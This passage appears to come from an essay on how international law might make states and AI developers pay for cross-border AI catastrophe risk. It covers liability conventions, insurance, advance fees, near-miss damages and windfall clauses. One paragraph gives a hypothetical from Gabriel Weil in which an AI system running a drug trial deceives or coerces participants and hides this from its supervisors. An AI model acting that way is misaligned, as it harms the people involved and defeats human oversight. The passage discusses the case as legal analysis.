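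The difficulty is that "should" does not create a binding duty. According to a United Nations introduction to the two texts, the General Assembly only "took note" of both. Neither has become a treaty, although courts treat the basic duty of prevention as binding custom. The commission took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025, and UNIDIR reports that its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged in her first study in April 2026 that the law is unclear.

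### A satellite and a reactor

States have accepted a much stricter rule for spacecraft. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object is liable for any damage the object does on the ground, even if the state took every precaution. This liability has no financial limit and covers private launches from the state's territory as well as its own. The United States, Russia and China are all parties. An equivalent treaty for AI would make the American government liable for an accident at an American company, without proof that its regulators were at fault.

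The convention's main test came in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. No one is known to have been hurt. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed just over C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without admitting liability. Canada therefore waited three years to recover about a fifth of what it had spent, even though the rule was strict, the satellite's owner was known and the costs were modest.

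The Soviet Union paid no compensation to the other states that received fallout from Chernobyl, and it belonged to neither of the two international conventions on nuclear liability. Britain restricted the movement and sale of sheep on almost 10,000 farms, some of them until 2012, and compensated the farmers itself. No government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union. Some of the affected governments ran reactors of their own and may not have wanted to set a precedent. Rival states building AI could have the same reason not to press claims against each other, which would leave the claims to states with less influence.

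### Applying these rules to AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that governments have a duty to regulate AI's risk to human survival, even though nobody can say how likely extinction is. Under the precautionary principle, which the paper treats as a general principle of international law, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious or irreversible harm. The paper applies this principle to the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people as well as not to kill them.

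Lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle, as the paper accepts, so a builder's government could contest the first step. The duty is also to regulate, not to pay, so it would help an exposed state argue that a builder had been careless but would not by itself get that state any money.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) deals with what happens after harm occurs. National liability rules assume that the developer, the user and the victim are all subject to the same courts. Tran imagines a South-East Asian company whose medical chatbot, built on an American model, gives patients bad advice. The company is fairly easy to hold liable, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Tran draws on nuclear liability, vaccine injury schemes and financial rescues, and concludes that some mix of strict liability, pooled funds and international risk-sharing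 will probably be necessary. Rivalry between the United States and China makes any of these hard to agree on.

### When nobody is left to pay

All of these rules provide for payment after an accident, but a bad enough accident would make payment impossible. A bankrupt company cannot pay, and after human extinction there would be nobody to pay or to collect. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it could never pay what a court might order.

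Liability deters a builder less if it could not pay for all the harm, even in a disaster that people survive. Suppose the builder could pay the others at most 100, however much harm it did. At a 10 per cent risk, its expected liability would be 10 instead of 360, so it would still expect to gain 40 by going ahead. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

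Four approaches try to get some or all of the money paid while someone can still pay it.

| Approach | When the builder pays | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | Before building or switching on the system | Exposed states, or a public fund |
| Insurance | Premiums before an accident, claims after it | Victims, up to a limit |
| Damages for near misses | After a small accident that could have been a catastrophe | Victims of the small accident |
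| Windfall sharing | After the system succeeds | Whoever the pledge names |

### Payment in advance

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers pay their government a fee for each large training run, equal to the run's expected harm. The fee for a run with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would be $2 billion. Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear operators once paid for a government guarantee because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower its fee by running a plant more safely.

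To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer, and earns more if their answer is more common than people predicted. An expert who expects most others to answer honestly then earns the most by answering honestly too. A developer would still want to understate the danger it poses, so the government could ignore that developer's answers when setting its fee.

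Each developer would be free to exaggerate its competitors' danger, which Trout mentions as a reason developers would not collude. The problem would be more serious between states. If Chinese experts helped to set American fees, the United States would have good reason to distrust them, and China would have good reason to distrust American experts who helped to set Chinese fees.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research, with larger government top-ups for projects that many developers support. This would protect exposed states indirectly but pay them nothing. An international version could divide the fees among those states in proportion to what each stands to lose. People could then use the money whether or not the catastrophe happened, which no payment made afterwards would allow.

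### Insurance

Nuclear law has a working example of insurance for disasters that cross borders. Tran describes the Paris Convention, which covers much of Western Europe. It makes a reactor's operator liable without proof of fault and directs all claims to that operator. At least €700 million comes from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its state and €300 million from the member states together. The Japanese government's 2016 estimate of the cost of the Fukushima disaster was about a hundred times the €1.5 billion total.

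*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), a companion paper by Trout, recommends a similar system for AI. Developers alone would be liable for critical accidents, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Even under unlimited liability, a company's liability stops in practice at what it can pay. A cap set well above that amount, with compulsory insurance to match, would therefore make more money available.

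In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the nuclear model for AI, arguing that capping liability makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims. Governments know how to make nuclear plants safe through regulation, so they can relieve operators of the largest losses. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe this way, so developers need to bear those losses themselves.

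Deciding who should carry the insurance is also hard. A reactor has one operator, usually a large one, but an AI accident might involve a rich developer and a small company, based in a poor country, that adapted the developer's model. Tran warns that such small companies might be unable to cover the liability, and that minimum sums like those in the Paris Convention could shut poorer states out. If governments make up the difference, taxpayers bear losses from a technology that developers profit from.

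Compulsory liability has to come before insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance alone is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they cause. A developer that owes foreign victims nothing has no reason to insure against harming them.

### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe even if it does not happen. If a system does limited harm but could easily have done much more, the court would add punitive damages for the larger danger.

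In Weil's example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

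This is the same $2 billion as Trout's fee, but the developer pays it only if a near miss happens and somebody sues. If the developer put the chance of that at one in ten, its expected bill would be $200 million, and the court would have to award $20 billion to restore the full incentive. Weil's example leaves out this adjustment, though Weil accepts that the scheme fails if dangerous systems rarely give a warning.

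Trout doubts that punitive damages would work even with warnings. Damages 200 times the size of the actual harm might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, and courts' estimates of the danger would vary widely. A developer might decide that its money was better spent on good lawyers than on safety. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. Legislatures could also write the rule in advance.

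Developers might learn to prevent small accidents but not large ones. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes this problem and wants damages to depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. The break-ins of 2026 show that warnings occur. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that more than a dozen American state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack. Estimating the chance of catastrophe that those accidents revealed would be much harder.

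The scheme has further drawbacks for exposed states, most of them described in *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024). A court in the victim's country may be unable to enforce its judgment if the developer has few assets there. Developers may move to countries with weaker rules. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials respond more to politics than to damages, so the scheme would have little effect on a state that ran its own AI project. A treaty under which states enforced each other's judgments would help with the first problem, but Weil thinks the United States and China may never agree to one.

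From an exposed state's point of view, the money would also go to the wrong people. The participants in the drug trial would share $2 billion for a danger the whole world had faced. That is acceptable if the purpose is to deter developers, but it does not compensate anyone else for their exposure.

American campaigners are pursuing a simpler version. A model bill that the Future of Life Institute (2026) published in July would make frontier developers strictly liable, allow class actions and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability leaves people worse off if the extra safety is worth less than the rise in their costs of insuring against injury.

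### Sharing a windfall

A windfall clause is a promise by a developer to give away a large share of its profits if AI makes it extraordinarily rich. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to spread the benefits of AI. It could also make a race safer, because competitors have less reason to neglect safety in pursuit of profits they would have to share.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a pledge to share windfall profits to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by what a competitor loses by coming second. The pledge shrinks that loss. It takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no one risks giving money away while the others keep theirs.

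The table applies the paper's formulas to two competitors whose abilities vary at random. Each values coming second to a safe winner half as much as winning, and values a dollar given away at 75 cents. Payoffs are scaled so that safely keeping the whole prize is worth 1.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Each competitor's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| 25% | 19% | 0.61 |
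| 50% | 14% | 0.65 |
| 75% | 7% | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.75 |

The competitors do better by giving away more of the prize, because it is worth nothing after a disaster. Pledging all of it benefits them if they value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. With five competitors, the chance of disaster without a pledge rises to 45 per cent, and the threshold for a full pledge falls to 33 cents.

A smaller pledge is enough once everyone knows who is ahead. Suppose the leader, given its advantage, would choose a safety level of 60 per cent. If it pledges 47 per cent of the prize, it can make its system completely safe, and its own expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.88.

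States outside the race would benefit too. If a disaster would lose them 3,600, the fall in risk from 23 to 14 per cent under a half pledge would be worth about 335 to them before they received any money. This is much better than the result in Tan's model for sharing the prize, where small shares achieve little. But the paper models firms, assumes that a disaster hurts every competitor equally, and allows a competitor to become completely safe by slowing down. None of these assumptions is reliable for two governments building superintelligence.

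A windfall clause compensates exposed states only if all goes well, which is the opposite fault from liability. The payment therefore has to be larger than the expected loss to make up for the danger on average. At a 2 per cent risk, states with an expected loss of 72 would need about 73 of the builder's gain of 100 whenever the system worked. At 10 per cent they would need 400, four times the builder's gain. A builder that became dominant could also break its promise. An advance payment avoids that problem, but the builder has to find the money before it has earned anything.

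### Objections to paying

Exposed states may also benefit from AI, perhaps enough to cancel the debt. At a 10 per cent risk in the running example, a gain of 100 from a working system lowers the debt to 270, and a gain of 400 removes it. Such gains also lowered the most these states would pay for restraint. It seems fair to subtract gains only from the claims of the states that receive them. A country that cannot afford the new medicines has the same claim as before, even if those medicines cure many patients elsewhere.

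Customers also pay for much of what they get from AI, so the price should be subtracted from their gains. Weil argues that if AI brings benefits its developers cannot charge for, governments can reward those benefits with subsidies, which is more precise than excusing developers for the harm they cause.

A victim may be unable to prove what caused the harm. Several companies in different countries may have trained, adapted and used the same model, and nobody may be able to explain why it failed. In Axios' article, the law professor Anat Lior replies that courts can assign liability without understanding a system's inner workings. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. Weil also expects AI harms to be easier to trace than damage from carbon emissions, which mix in the atmosphere.

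A claim against a state is harder than one against a company, because the victim usually has to show that the government itself failed to take proper care. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that states that breach their duties may owe reparation, but only if the link between the breach and the damage is sufficiently direct and certain. Australia learned about the Medicare breach mainly because OpenAI admitted it, whereas a government protecting its own secret project might admit nothing. Payments in advance avoid the question of who caused an accident, but the parties would have to agree on the risk.

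The objection that states would treat payment as permission to impose the risk is harder to answer. In an experiment at day-care centres in Haifa, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) had some centres fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw the extra care as a service they could buy, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A state that had paid others for the risk of an AI accident might similarly feel less obliged to reduce that risk.

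But the Haifa fine was small. At a 10 per cent risk, a builder charged the full 360 would stop, because it expects to gain only 50. If the charge were 30, it would go ahead and could claim to have settled its debt. A payment that low could be worse than none, particularly if poor governments accepted it because they needed the money, or if rulers kept it while their citizens bore the risk. An agreement could guard against this by setting a maximum risk that no state may exceed, whatever it pays. Under the 2001 articles, too, a state's duty to prevent harm continues even after it has paid.
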